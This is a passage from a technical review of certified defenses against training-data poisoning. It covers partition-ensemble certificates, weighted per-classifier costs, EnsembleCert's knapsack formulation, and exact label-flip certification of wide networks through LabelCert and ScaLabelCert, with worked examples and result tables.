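The general argument has the same steps. Let $R$ be the certified radius of the single model. Splitting the data at random into $T$ parts, and shrinking the neighbourhood in proportion, leaves each base classifier with a radius of about $R/T$. In the best case for the defender all $T$ vote for the winner, and the attacker must switch $\lceil T/2 \rceil$ of them. The expected certificate is then about

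$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{2} \right\rceil \frac{R}{T} - 1 \;=\; \frac{R}{2} + \frac{R}{2T} - 1,$$

which approaches half of $R$ as the training set and the number of parts grow. The loss has the same cause as in an election decided by districts, where a party can win with a bare majority in just over half the districts and no votes elsewhere. An attacker can likewise ignore almost half of the training data.

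The estimate assumes that each part keeps a sizeable neighbourhood. It counts $R/T$ changes per switch, but switching a model takes one more change than the model withstands, which matters if $R/T$ is small. At the extreme, 1,111 parts with one neighbour each would nearly reproduce the original vote of 803 to 308, and almost nothing would be lost.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report a similar result for neural networks. When distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, one very wide network trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the certified accuracy of their best ensemble, with 10 parts, was zero.

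### Retraining with examples left out

For other kinds of model, Hammoudeh and Lowd use brute force to find how many deletions it takes to change a prediction. They train a base model on its full part of the training data, then retrain it once for each example in that part, leaving that example out. If all these models give the same answer on a test input, changing that answer takes at least two deletions. This method uses the training procedure but doesn't inspect the parameters, and it works for any model whose training is deterministic.

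Proving that it takes at least $r$ training changes to alter a base model's prediction requires training a model for every way of leaving out up to $r - 1$ examples. For a part with $n$ examples, that is on the order of $n^{r-1}$ models. With 1,000 examples, proving a minimum of 2 changes takes 1,001 models, 3 changes takes 500,501 and 4 changes takes nearly 167 million. The same models serve for every test input, but each prediction requires running all of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that certified machine unlearning, which removes an example's influence from a trained model, might replace the retraining.

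The method covers only deletions, since no list of retrained models can include every example that an attacker might insert. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a slight restriction and point to attackers who can insert examples but not delete any. A deletion certificate computed on the received data is useful against them. The clean training set is the received set minus the inserted examples, so if no removal of up to $R$ examples changes the answer, a model trained on the clean set would have given the same one. The guarantee does not cover attackers who flip labels or who both insert and delete examples.

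### Overlapping training sets

In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues send each small block of training data to several base classifiers, so the numbers of changes needed to switch each vote can't simply be added. If the "cat" voters that take 1, 4 and 6 changes to switch all train on a common block, six changes to that block count towards all three switches. The attack may then take 6 changes instead of 11, so the certificate would be 5.

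Finding the attack with the fewest training changes now means choosing which blocks to corrupt. Even if one change is enough in every case, the attacker must find the fewest blocks that together reach $s$ of the majority voters. This is the partial set cover problem, and Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that computing the best certificate is NP-hard for an arbitrary assignment of blocks to base classifiers. Wang and colleagues avoid the search by adding up the damage from the worst blocks. Their sum counts a base classifier twice if two of those blocks feed it, so the certificate is sound but can be too low.

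Hammoudeh and Lowd considered fast approximation algorithms, but the error margins usually cancelled the gain from overlap or from weighted costs. They wrote the problem as an integer program instead. Let $\omega_j$ be the number of changes to block $j$, and let $\delta_t$ be 1 if the attacker switches majority voter $t$ and 0 otherwise. The program is

$$\min \sum_j \omega_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t \delta_t \ge s, \qquad r_t\,\delta_t \le \sum_{j \text{ feeds } t} \omega_j ,$$

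where the $\omega_j$ are whole numbers. The second condition means that a switch counts only if the blocks feeding that voter have received at least $r_t$ changes in total. The certificate is the minimum less one. They gave the solver 1,200 seconds per problem, and most runs either finished almost at once or used the full time. A run that stops early can still return a lower bound on the minimum, which gives a valid but smaller certificate.

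Hammoudeh and Lowd's unit-cost program can certify one change too many. It finds the fewest changes that switch $s - 1$ votes and certifies that number. This is correct when the parts are disjoint, because one more switch then takes one more change. But suppose five base classifiers agree, so $s = 3$, and three of them train on the same block. One change is enough to switch two votes, so the program certifies one change, although that change could switch all three votes and overturn the result. The weighted version avoids this error by requiring $s$ switches and then subtracting one from the number of changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that the weighted figure is sometimes lower by one, but attributed this to slack in the weighted program.

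### Results on six datasets

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the certificates on five regression datasets and one classification dataset. Ames and Austin contain house prices in two American cities, Diamonds contains diamond prices, Weather contains ground temperatures, and Life contains life expectancies. Spambase contains emails labelled as spam or not. The training sets range from about 2,600 examples for Ames and Life to 308,000 for Weather. A regression prediction counts as correct if it is within 15% of the true price, 3 °C of the true temperature or 3 years of the true life expectancy. A certified prediction must stay within that range under attack.

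For each dataset they used either ridge regression or XGBoost, whichever did better on held-out data. Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and XGBoost adds together many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, they tested only whether each cost was at least 2. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at selected attack sizes, all of which a unit-cost certificate could in principle cover.

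| Dataset (base model) | Parts | Changes | Disjoint, unit cost | Disjoint, weighted | Overlapping, unit cost | Overlapping, weighted | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (ridge) | 1,501 | 600 | 54.3 | 71.4 | 55.1 | 72.2 | 22.9 |
| Diamonds (ridge) | 151 | 70 | 38.6 | 62.4 | 42.2 | 64.7 | 15.5 |
| Spambase (ridge) | 25 | 10 | 57.3 | 73.2 | 65.0 | 76.4 | 63.4 |
| Spambase (ridge) | 301 | 90 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 34.6 | 53.7 | 61.7 |
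| Ames (XGBoost) | 25 | 12 | 11.0 | 23.7 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Life (XGBoost) | 201 | 60 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 34.4 | 23.4 |
| Austin (XGBoost) | 701 | 80 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 27.0 | 32.9 |

The weighted columns cover only deletions, while the disjoint unit-cost column also covers insertions, so part of the improvement comes from assuming a weaker attacker.

With disjoint parts, the gains were large for ridge regression and small or absent for XGBoost. On Austin, the weighted and unit-cost figures were identical at every attack size reported. A likely reason is that removing one example shifts a linear fit only slightly but can change where a tree splits the data. The evidence for this is indirect, because the published results never compare the two models on the same dataset. The size of the parts does not explain the difference, since Spambase's weighted certificates improved with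 only about 14 examples per part, while Austin's did not improve with up to about 235.

Weighted costs often helped more when the training sets overlapped. On Spambase with 301 parts and 90 changes, they added 3.2 points to the disjoint ensemble and 19.1 to the overlapping one. With disjoint parts, an attacker can target only the fragile base classifiers. In the overlapping Spambase ensemble, each block feeds 17 base classifiers, some fragile and some not, so a single change rarely switches all of them.

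At small attack sizes, the overlapping unit-cost figures sometimes exceed the weighted ones. For example, on Ames with 25 parts, the unit-cost figure at one change is 86.8% and the weighted figure is 85.2%. The unit-cost program can wrongly certify an extra change, which would produce such a difference.

The nearest-neighbour models were certified against the largest attacks but were often inaccurate. Each used about half the training set as its neighbourhood, which makes the vote hard to overturn but only loosely related to the test input. On Weather, the nearest-neighbour model had a certified accuracy of 23.8% at one change, compared with 86.0% for the disjoint ensemble with 51 parts. On Spambase, its certified accuracy was still 58.3% at 180 changes, but its 64.0% at one change is hardly better than the roughly 61% a classifier would score by labelling every email as not spam.

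Proving that at least two training changes are needed to flip any base model's vote roughly doubles the maximum number of changes that can be certified, compared with assuming that one is enough. Doubling the number of parts would have a similar effect but would halve the data for each base model. On Diamonds, counting the changes needed for each model certified 38.0% of predictions at 300 changes with 501 parts, while assuming one was enough certified 24.7% with 1,001 parts. On Weather, at 600 changes, counting certified 71.4% with 1,501 parts, and assuming one was enough certified 67.7% with 3,001 parts.

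The leave-out models made training much slower. On one processor core, the disjoint Spambase ensemble with 25 parts took 0.8 seconds to train without them and 109 seconds with them. For Austin with 51 parts, the time rose from 111 seconds to about seven hours, and the disjoint certificate did not improve. Overlap multiplied these times by a further 17 for Spambase and 13 for Austin, although the models can train in parallel.

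Where the base models were stable, the limit of 2 changes per model limited the certificates. With 51 parts on Weather, the largest possible certificate is 25 changes if one change is assumed to be enough to make any base model wrong, and 51 if every model is counted as needing two. The disjoint ensemble certified 76.8% of predictions at 50 changes. This is possible only if all 51 base models are within 3 °C of the true temperature and deleting one example could push almost none of them out of that range. The models may actually withstand far more changes, since each had about 6,000 training examples. To prove by retraining that a model needs even 3 changes, Hammoudeh and Lowd would have had to train about 18 million models for each part.

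## EnsembleCert: combining label-flip certificates across partitions

EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, certifies partition ensembles against label flips and handles any number of classes. It works with perturbation costs in the dozens, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd's retraining stopped at a cost of 2.

EnsembleCert assumes, as SS-DPA does, that the attacker can only flip labels. Its input is the minimum number of flips needed to make each base classifier predict each class, which a separate certifier supplies. For very wide neural networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtain these numbers by treating each network as a kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. EnsembleCert then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction.

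### Why each class needs its own cost

Suppose eleven base classifiers give six votes to class A, three to B and two to C, and ties go to the earlier class. Half the gap between A and B is 1.5, so the black-box certificate covers 1 flip. Now suppose we also know how many label flips it takes to switch each base classifier's vote to each of the other classes, and that these numbers are the same for base classifiers with the same original vote.

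| Switch | Label flips | Votes B gains on A | Votes C gains on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| A to C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C to B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B to C | 8 | −1 | 1 |

The table omits switches to A because they only help the current winner. We assume that these switches take at least as many flips as the others.

B trails A by three votes and loses ties against it, so B has to gain four votes on A to win. The smallest attack that achieves this takes 10 flips, 4 to move both of C's votes to B and 6 to move two of A's votes to C. This leaves A with four votes, B with five and C with two. Moving two votes directly from A to B would take 20 flips.

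C trails A by four votes and has to gain five on it. Moving three votes from A to C takes 9 flips and leaves A and B with three votes each and C with five. The attack that needs the fewest flips therefore makes the third-placed class win, and the white-box certificate covers 8 flips.

A certifier who considered only direct switches from A to the runner-up would have certified 19 flips, although 9 are enough to change the answer. This shortcut is safe under the unit-cost assumption, where every switch takes one flip, because the attacker can then do no better than moving votes from the winner to the runner-up. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that when switches take different numbers of flips, the certifier needs those numbers for all classes and all base classifiers, including classifiers that did not vote for the winner.

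### The integer program

Let $T$ be the number of base classifiers, $K$ the number of classes and $c^*$ the winning class. The cost $r_i^c$ is the smallest number of labels in part $i$ that the attacker must flip to make base classifier $i$ vote for class $c$. It is 0 for the class that the classifier already votes for. The variable $v_i^c$ is 1 if classifier $i$ votes for $c$ after the attack and 0 otherwise. The fewest flips that make a given rival $c'$ win are then

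$$P(c') = \min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{K} r_i^c\, v_i^c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(v_i^{c'} - v_i^{c}\big) \ge \mathbb{1}[c < c'] \;\text{ for all } c \ne c',$$

with exactly one vote per base classifier. The conditions require $c'$ to finish level with or ahead of every later class, and strictly ahead of every earlier one, which would win a tie. The certificate is one flip less than the cheapest attack on behalf of any rival:

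$$R = \min_{c' \ne c^*} P(c') - 1.$$

As in the two-class case, this certificate is exact if the costs are exact, and sound if they are lower bounds. Upper bounds on the costs give an upper bound on the true radius.

If changing each base classifier's vote took exactly one label flip, EnsembleCert would reduce to the black-box formula, which certifies half the vote gap. Changing a vote always takes at least one flip, so EnsembleCert never certifies less than the black-box formula does for the same votes.

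### Beating the winner is enough

The program has $T \times K$ yes-or-no variables, 10,000 of them for 1,000 parts and ten classes, and trying every combination is out of the question. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring $c'$ to beat every other class at once. Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop all these conditions except the one for the original winner. Let $Q(c')$ be the fewest flips that put $c'$ ahead of $c^*$, whatever happens to the remaining classes. They prove that

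$$\min_{c' \ne c^*} P(c') = \min_{c' \ne c^*} Q(c').$$

An attack that makes $c'$ win also puts $c'$ ahead of $c^*$, so $Q(c') \le P(c')$ for every rival $c'$.

For the other direction, take the attack with the fewest flips that puts some rival ahead of $c^*$. After this attack $c^*$ no longer wins, so some other class $z$ does, and $P(z)$ is at most the number of flips in this attack. The smallest $P$ is therefore at most the smallest $Q$, and the two are equal.

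The theorem concerns only the minimum over all rivals. For a single rival, the two problems can have very different answers. Suppose the vote is still six, three and two, but a switch from A to C takes 1 flip and every other switch takes 20. Four switches from A to C put B ahead of A, three votes to two, so $Q(B) = 4$. But C then has six votes and wins. To make B win, the attacker also has to move a vote directly to B, and the smallest attack that does this takes 22 flips. This does not affect the certificate, because C can win after 3 flips and both minimums are 3.

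### A knapsack with at most three choices per classifier

The simpler problem is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one selects items to get the most value within a weight limit. In the multiple-choice version, the items come in groups and one must pick exactly one from each. Here each base classifier is a group, and few of its possible votes are worth considering:

- A classifier that voted for the winner can keep its vote, switch to $c'$, or switch to whichever class takes the fewest flips. Switching to $c'$ closes the gap by two votes, and switching to another class closes it by one.
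- A classifier that voted for a third class can keep its vote or switch to $c'$, which closes the gap by one.
- A classifier that already votes for $c'$ keeps its vote.

The attacker wants to close the whole gap $d$ between $c^*$ and $c'$, plus one vote if $c^*$ wins ties, with the fewest label flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues convert this to the usual knapsack form by subtracting each flip count from the largest flip count and each reduction in the gap from 2. Minimising flips then becomes maximising value, and the gap to be closed becomes a weight limit.

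Standard dynamic programming solves the problem by filling in a table. Let $F(i,g)$ be the fewest flips that close the gap by at least $g$ votes using only the first $i$ base classifiers. Each entry follows from the previous row:

$$F(i,g) = \min_{o} \big\{ \mathrm{flips}(o) + F\big(i-1,\ \max(0,\, g - \mathrm{closed}(o))\big) \big\},$$

where $o$ runs over the choices for classifier $i$. The table starts with $F(0,0)=0$ and infinity for every larger gap.

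Knapsack problems are hard in general because the weights can be very large, which makes the table large too. Here the weights count votes and the gap cannot exceed $T$, so the table has at most about $T^2$ entries, however many flips a switch takes. Repeating the calculation for each rival takes time of order $K T^2$. With 1,000 parts and ten classes, that is fewer than 30 million elementary steps per test input.

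### Costs from other certifiers

EnsembleCert takes as input the number of label flips needed to switch a prediction to each other class, and these numbers can come from any certifier. But most certifiers against poisoning determine only whether a prediction survives a given number of flips, not which class would replace it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues adapt such a certifier by raising the number of flips until it can no longer guarantee the prediction. They use that number as a lower bound on the flips needed to switch to each other class.

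This loses some of the benefit. In the first example, a certifier of this kind would show that a classifier voting for A withstands 2 flips, but we would have to assume that a third could change its vote to either B or C. Two switches from A to B would then appear to take 6 flips instead of 20, and the certificate would drop from 8 to 5.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with linear networks of ordinary width, using the method of Sosnin and colleagues, which tracks the range of parameter values that poisoned training could produce. They tested only small numbers of parts because repeating the certification for more and more flips took so much computation. Certified accuracy was still substantially higher than with the votes alone.

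They also used smoothed linear classifiers, for which Rosenfeld and colleagues had devised a certificate in 2020. Each returns the result expected if every training label were randomly changed with a fixed probability. The certificate bounds the chance that these changes favour a particular rival class over the winning one, so it does give a separate minimum number of label flips for each rival. White-box knowledge again helped substantially when the number of parts was low to intermediate.

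The program could in principle cover attackers who alter training images but not labels, if each cost were the number of altered images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest this extension but say that no efficient certificate for the base classifiers against such attacks exists yet. The ensemble would also have to change, since SS-DPA assumes the images are trustworthy.

### Medians of 219 and 356 flips

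Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They placed idealised networks of infinite width, whose training they could describe exactly, on top of feature extractors that Levine and Feizi had trained without labels. The MNIST network had one convolutional layer. The CIFAR-10 network had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, which makes it equivalent to a linear model on the extracted features.

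In one set of experiments, training such a network amounts to kernel regression, which fits the training labels by least squares with a penalty whose strength is the regularization parameter $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fit follow individual labels less closely, so a flipped label has less effect. Each median below is the number of flips up to which half of the correctly classified test images are certified.

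| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Parts | Labels per part | Most the votes alone could certify | Median with EnsembleCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 173 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 5,000 | 6 | 356 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1,200 | 50 | 600 | 82 |

For the same ten base classifiers on CIFAR-10, white-box knowledge raised the median certified number of label flips more than fortyfold. If all ten classifiers agree on an image, five or six must change their votes to change the ensemble's prediction. If the smallest successful attack takes 220 flips, that is around 40 flips per changed vote, or just under 1% of the labels in one part of the training set.

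Mohgaonkar and colleagues emphasise the smaller improvement, which is between the two CIFAR-10 rows. With 1,000 parts, the white-box and black-box certificates have the same median, so comparing the rows also compares white-box certification of 10 classifiers with black-box certification of 1,000. The smaller ensemble is certified to withstand about a quarter more flips.

With more than two classes, computing a base classifier's cost for a specific class is NP-hard, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran EnsembleCert once with lower bounds on the costs and once with upper bounds. The two sets of medians largely coincided, which leaves little room for a better certificate for these ensembles. A low median therefore reflects the ensemble's fragility rather than a loose bound.

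Certification took about 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 parts and just under 2 minutes with 500. On MNIST, it took between 8 seconds and about 4 minutes. At 2 minutes each, 10,000 test images would take almost two weeks on the same hardware, whereas computing half the vote gap takes almost no time. Computing the upper bounds on the costs takes most of the time when there are few parts, but solving the knapsack problem takes most of it when there are many. Certification is therefore slowest with many parts, where white-box knowledge adds least. In the workshop poster *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar and colleagues propose giving up some exactness for speed.

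### Why the gain disappears

The certificate is roughly the number of votes the attacker has to switch multiplied by the average number of label flips per switch. Adding parts increases the number of votes to switch, as long as the winning class keeps its share of the votes. But each part then contains fewer labels, so the average number of flips per switch falls. This average cannot fall below 1, at which point the white-box certificate equals the black-box one. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each base classifier has only about five labelled examples per class.

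With weak regularization, the number of flips needed to switch a part's prediction is close to 1 even when the part is large, because kernel regression with a small $\lambda$ closely follows its training labels. On CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 0.01$, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts, as it would if every switch took one flip, and white-box knowledge helped little. The trend reversed somewhere between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$. On MNIST, it reversed at much smaller values, with white-box knowledge helping little at $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a lot at $\lambda = 0.1$.

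Mohgaonkar and colleagues also trained the networks with a different loss, which makes them equivalent to support vector machines, another kind of kernel method. With this loss, the CIFAR-10 median hardly depended on the number of parts until the white-box and black-box certificates met. The same was true for telling 1s from 7s. On MNIST with all ten digits, the median fell sharply and then levelled off.

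Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument about splitting nearest-neighbour models helps explain the flat curves. With the strong regularization used here, the support vector machine acts as a vote of all the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the test input. As with nearest neighbours, doubling the number of parts roughly halves the label flips needed to change one part's prediction but doubles the number of predictions that must change.

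*Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a student thesis by Ooi at Imperial College London, provides separate evidence that the loss comes from having less data per part. Ooi combined partition voting with the parameter-range method of Sosnin and colleagues, and tested the combination on separating two interleaved half-moons of points in the plane, with up to 20 poisoned training examples. When Ooi divided 50,000 examples among the base classifiers, the certified share of test points fell from 93.41% for a single model to 87.39% for five and 82.06% for ten. When each model instead received 10,000 examples, the share rose from 75.32% for one to 87.39% for five and 88.75% for ten.

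In the fixed-total experiment, the ensemble's certified accuracy exceeded the single model's only with 65 or more base classifiers. With that many, the parameter-range method gave almost no information about how much poison each classifier withstood, so the certificate was effectively the black-box one. Part of this loss of information may come from the method itself, because its bounds loosen when a model trains on less data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' results can't be explained this way, because their upper and lower bounds agree closely.

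### What changes with another base learner

Mohgaonkar and colleagues keep the base learner and its regularization fixed whenever they compare few parts with many. Their results show that a strongly regularized learner does not need many parts to be robust, and that splitting its data further can make the ensemble worse. These comparisons don't establish that ten parts give the largest guarantee available on CIFAR-10.

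Levine and Feizi had already certified a median of 392 flips there with 1,000 parts, using only the votes. On MNIST, their median was over 600 at an accuracy above 93%, compared with EnsembleCert's median of 356. Their medians cover all test images, including misclassified ones, so counting only correctly classified images, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues do, could only raise them.

Vote margins may explain why the same number of parts gave such different results. With 1,000 parts, a black-box certificate of 173 flips means that the winning class leads by about 346 votes, while a certificate of 392 requires a lead of about 784. The strongly regularized base classifiers, with only 50 labels each, therefore disagree far more often than Levine and Feizi's. On MNIST, the median of 82 flips implies a lead of at most 165 votes out of 1,200. The drop from 356 to 82 therefore reflects both a learner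 that does poorly on small parts and how easily individual votes can be changed.

A fairer test would choose the best learner and regularization separately for each number of parts and compare the results at equal accuracy. Comparing medians alone is not enough because the median leaves out misclassified images, so an ensemble could improve its median by getting the difficult ones wrong.

On these two datasets, splitting the training data into many parts and using a votes-only certificate still gives the larger certified medians. EnsembleCert is more useful when training hundreds of base classifiers is impractical, or when an existing ensemble has few members, because a votes-only certificate could then badly understate the ensemble's robustness.

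### Whether EnsembleCert was the first

Mohgaonkar and colleagues call EnsembleCert the first certification framework for partition ensembles to use white-box knowledge of the base classifiers. Read literally, this is wrong, because Hammoudeh and Lowd had already presented a weighted certificate in 2022 as an improvement to both DPA and their own regression ensembles. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do not cite this work.

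The claim fails even if Hammoudeh and Lowd's retraining is discounted for observing only what a learning algorithm produces, not the inside of the model, because Ooi's thesis, from the 2024–25 academic year, used bounds on the parameters themselves. Ooi also believed that no existing ensemble certificate accounted for the robustness of individual members.

For two classes and an odd number of base classifiers, EnsembleCert gives the same certificate as the 2022 formula if both use the same number of label flips for changing each classifier's vote. Every useful switch closes the gap by two votes, so the attacker can choose the switches that need the fewest flips without solving a knapsack problem. The methods differ with three or more classes. The table applies each method to the first example, with six votes for A, three for B and two for C.

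| Method | Costs it uses | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| Half the vote gap | none | 1 |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, with B and C merged into "not A" | one per base classifier | 2 |
| Ooi | one per base classifier | 3 |
| EnsembleCert | one per base classifier | 5 |
| EnsembleCert | one per base classifier and class | 8 |

Merging B and C makes the two-class formula usable, but the formula then protects only A's absolute majority. A has six of the eleven votes and loses that majority after one switch, which takes 3 flips, although it would still win with five votes to three each for B and C. Ooi's program treats every switched classifier as if it had moved from the winner to the runner-up. It therefore counts switching both C voters, which takes 4 flips, as enough to overturn the result, although A would still lead B by six votes to five. EnsembleCert avoids both problems by recording which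 class each switched vote leaves and which it joins.

Ooi's program has the advantage of giving a collective guarantee, while EnsembleCert certifies each test input separately. With five base classifiers on the half-moons data and up to 20 poisoned examples, considering the test points together raised the certified share from 78.58% to 87.93%. The joint problem is much harder to solve, and in the experiments on image data Ooi had to process test inputs in batches and set time limits. Those experiments used no information about individual base classifiers.

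Mohgaonkar and colleagues' contribution is therefore narrower than they claim but still substantial. They showed how to combine class-specific costs exactly in polynomial time. They also applied the method to label flips on ten-class image data, with costs far above the 2 deletions at which Hammoudeh and Lowd stopped.

No published reply or extension appears to have tested EnsembleCert on other data. Votes-only certificates remain in use. For example, Ghitu and Wicker's 2026 work on language models gives a collective certificate for partition ensembles that relies entirely on the top class's vote lead over the second. Mohgaonkar and colleagues see the main obstacle to wider use of EnsembleCert as the shortage of certifiers that calculate how many training examples an attacker must change to obtain a particular wrong answer.

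## The cost of certifying a single base classifier against changed labels

EnsembleCert combines the numbers of label flips that change each base classifier's prediction, but finding those numbers is itself hard because the certifier has to consider every model that training on altered labels could produce. With 5,000 training labels and two classes, an attacker who can flip up to three labels can produce almost 21 billion sets of labels, and each could lead to a different model.

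One optimisation problem therefore sits inside another. Let $y$ be the clean labels, $\hat p$ the clean model's output on the test input $x$, whose sign gives the predicted class, and $L$ the training loss. The strongest attack with $r$ flips solves

$$\min_{\tilde y} \; \mathrm{sign}(\hat p)\, f_\theta(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde y - y\|_0 \le r, \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta', \tilde y).$$

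The prediction is safe if this minimum is positive. Here $\theta$ depends on $\tilde y$, whereas certification against altered test inputs alone can treat $\theta$ as fixed.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the smallest successful set of label changes is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, if the attacker knows only the victim's model family. They instead compute lower and upper bounds on the size of that set. A certifier who knows the exact training rule can sometimes do better.

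### Very wide networks as kernel methods

A neural network's output depends on the training labels through a large number of parameters, but very wide networks allow a shortcut. Let $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ be the list of how strongly the output at $x$ responds to each parameter. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares these lists for two inputs, averaged over the random parameters from which training starts:

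$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)\rangle\big].$$

The kernel measures how much a small training step on $x_j$ changes the output at $x_i$. For a linear model $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter is the matching coordinate of $x$, so the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs.

In a narrow network these responses change during training. In a wider one each parameter needs to change less, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant, so the network behaves like a kernel method. If it trains with the soft-margin loss, which penalises training examples on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it, it gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) with the NTK as its kernel.

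For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the SVM's output on a test input $t$ is $\sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$. Each training example contributes its label, multiplied by its similarity to the test input and by a weight $\alpha_i$. Training consists of choosing the weights:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; -\sum_i \alpha_i + \frac12 \sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \alpha_i \alpha_j Q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

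The regularization constant $C$ caps the influence of each example. Examples that the classifier gets right and that lie outside the margin receive weight 0, while those that are wrong or inside the margin receive weight $C$. Only examples exactly on the margin can have weights in between.

The problem now involves one weight per training example instead of a whole network, but it is still hard. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that example's contribution and can also change the weights of all the other examples.

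### LabelCert

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduces LabelCert, a method that solves this problem exactly. Choosing the SVM's weights is a convex problem, so the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities, describe its solutions completely. LabelCert adds these conditions to the attacker's problem, which turns the two nested optimisations into one.

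The conditions multiply labels by weights, which most solvers handle poorly. But a label can take only two values, so linear inequalities can represent each product exactly. This gives a mixed-integer linear program with three binary variables per training example. One indicates whether the attacker flips the example's label, and the other two indicate whether its weight is 0 and whether it is $C$.

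Corrupted features are harder to certify against than changed labels because they lead to products of two continuous quantities, which linear inequalities can only approximate. QPCert, an earlier method for such attacks from *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), also uses the NTK, but because of this approximation it is sound but not exact.

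Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on graph neural networks, which classify items such as scientific papers using both their features and the links between them. The method suits these tasks because they often have few labels. On a two-class version of the citation graph Cora-ML, with 20 labelled papers, certifying one prediction took from a few seconds to a few minutes. When the attacker could flip one label, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the best graph network and 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. The difference is not due to loose bounds, because the certificate is exact.

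LabelCert can also compute how many predictions a single set of flipped labels could change. With four of the 20 labels flipped, no graph network's prediction was safe from an attack designed for that prediction alone. But when the attacker had to use the same four flips against 50 papers, more than 40% of the predictions stayed the same for each network shown. This calculation took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

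With $K$ classes and $m$ labels, the exact program has $3Km + K - 1$ binary variables. On the citation graph Citeseer, with six classes and 20 labels per class, it took between 1 and 30 minutes per prediction. On the full seven-class Cora-ML, it did not finish in a reasonable time, although it had fewer labels and therefore fewer variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute this to the larger values of $C$ used there. A relaxed version, which treats the attacks on different classes as independent, took about 20 minutes per prediction and sometimes as long as six hours. On Citeseer, where the two could be compared, the relaxed certificates were almost as strong as the exact ones.

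These programs are far too slow for EnsembleCert. A single base classifier trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 labels in ten classes, so its program would need about 150,000 yes-or-no variables. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put LabelCert's practical limit at a few hundred training examples. More recently, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a label-flip certificate that scales to ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation graph.

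### ScaLabelCert: giving every label a fixed weight

Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the integer program by choosing a small enough $C$. Their method, ScaLabelCert, relies on a simple condition. If

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C},$$

then every training example receives the maximum weight, $\alpha_i = C$, whatever the labels are.

To prove this, they look at how the SVM's training objective changes with one weight:

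$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha_i} = \sum_j y_i y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij} - 1 \;\le\; C \sum_j |Q_{ij}| - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

Raising any weight never makes the objective worse, so every weight rises to the cap. For the classifier, this means $C$ is so small that all the examples together cannot push any training example beyond the margin. The loss therefore penalises every example, and each gets full weight.

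Flipping one label now leaves all the weights unchanged. Since $C$ multiplies every term equally, it does not affect the sign of the output, and the prediction becomes

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}\Big).$$

This is a vote of the training labels, weighted by similarity to the test input. Every $C$ that meets the condition gives the same predictions, so prediction doesn't require computing the exact threshold.

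Suppose six training labels contribute 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 towards the predicted class, for a sum of 2.4. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so it lowers the sum by twice that amount. The attacker's best single flip is the 0.9 label, which lowers the sum by 1.8, to 0.6, and the prediction does not change. Flipping the 0.6 label as well lowers the sum by another 1.2, to −0.6, and changes the prediction, so the certificate covers one flip.

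A greedy algorithm does the same for any number of labels. It sorts the contributions from largest to smallest and adds them up until the total exceeds half the original sum. The number of labels added is the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction, and the certificate is one less than that. No other choice of the same number of labels can have a larger total, so the algorithm is exact. For $n$ labels it takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, nearly all of them for sorting.

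The method also works for wide networks that train with a squared-error loss, which correspond to kernel regression. The output of kernel regression is always a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that do not depend on them:

$$\text{weights for } t \;=\; (Q_{\text{train}} + \lambda I)^{-1} Q_t,$$

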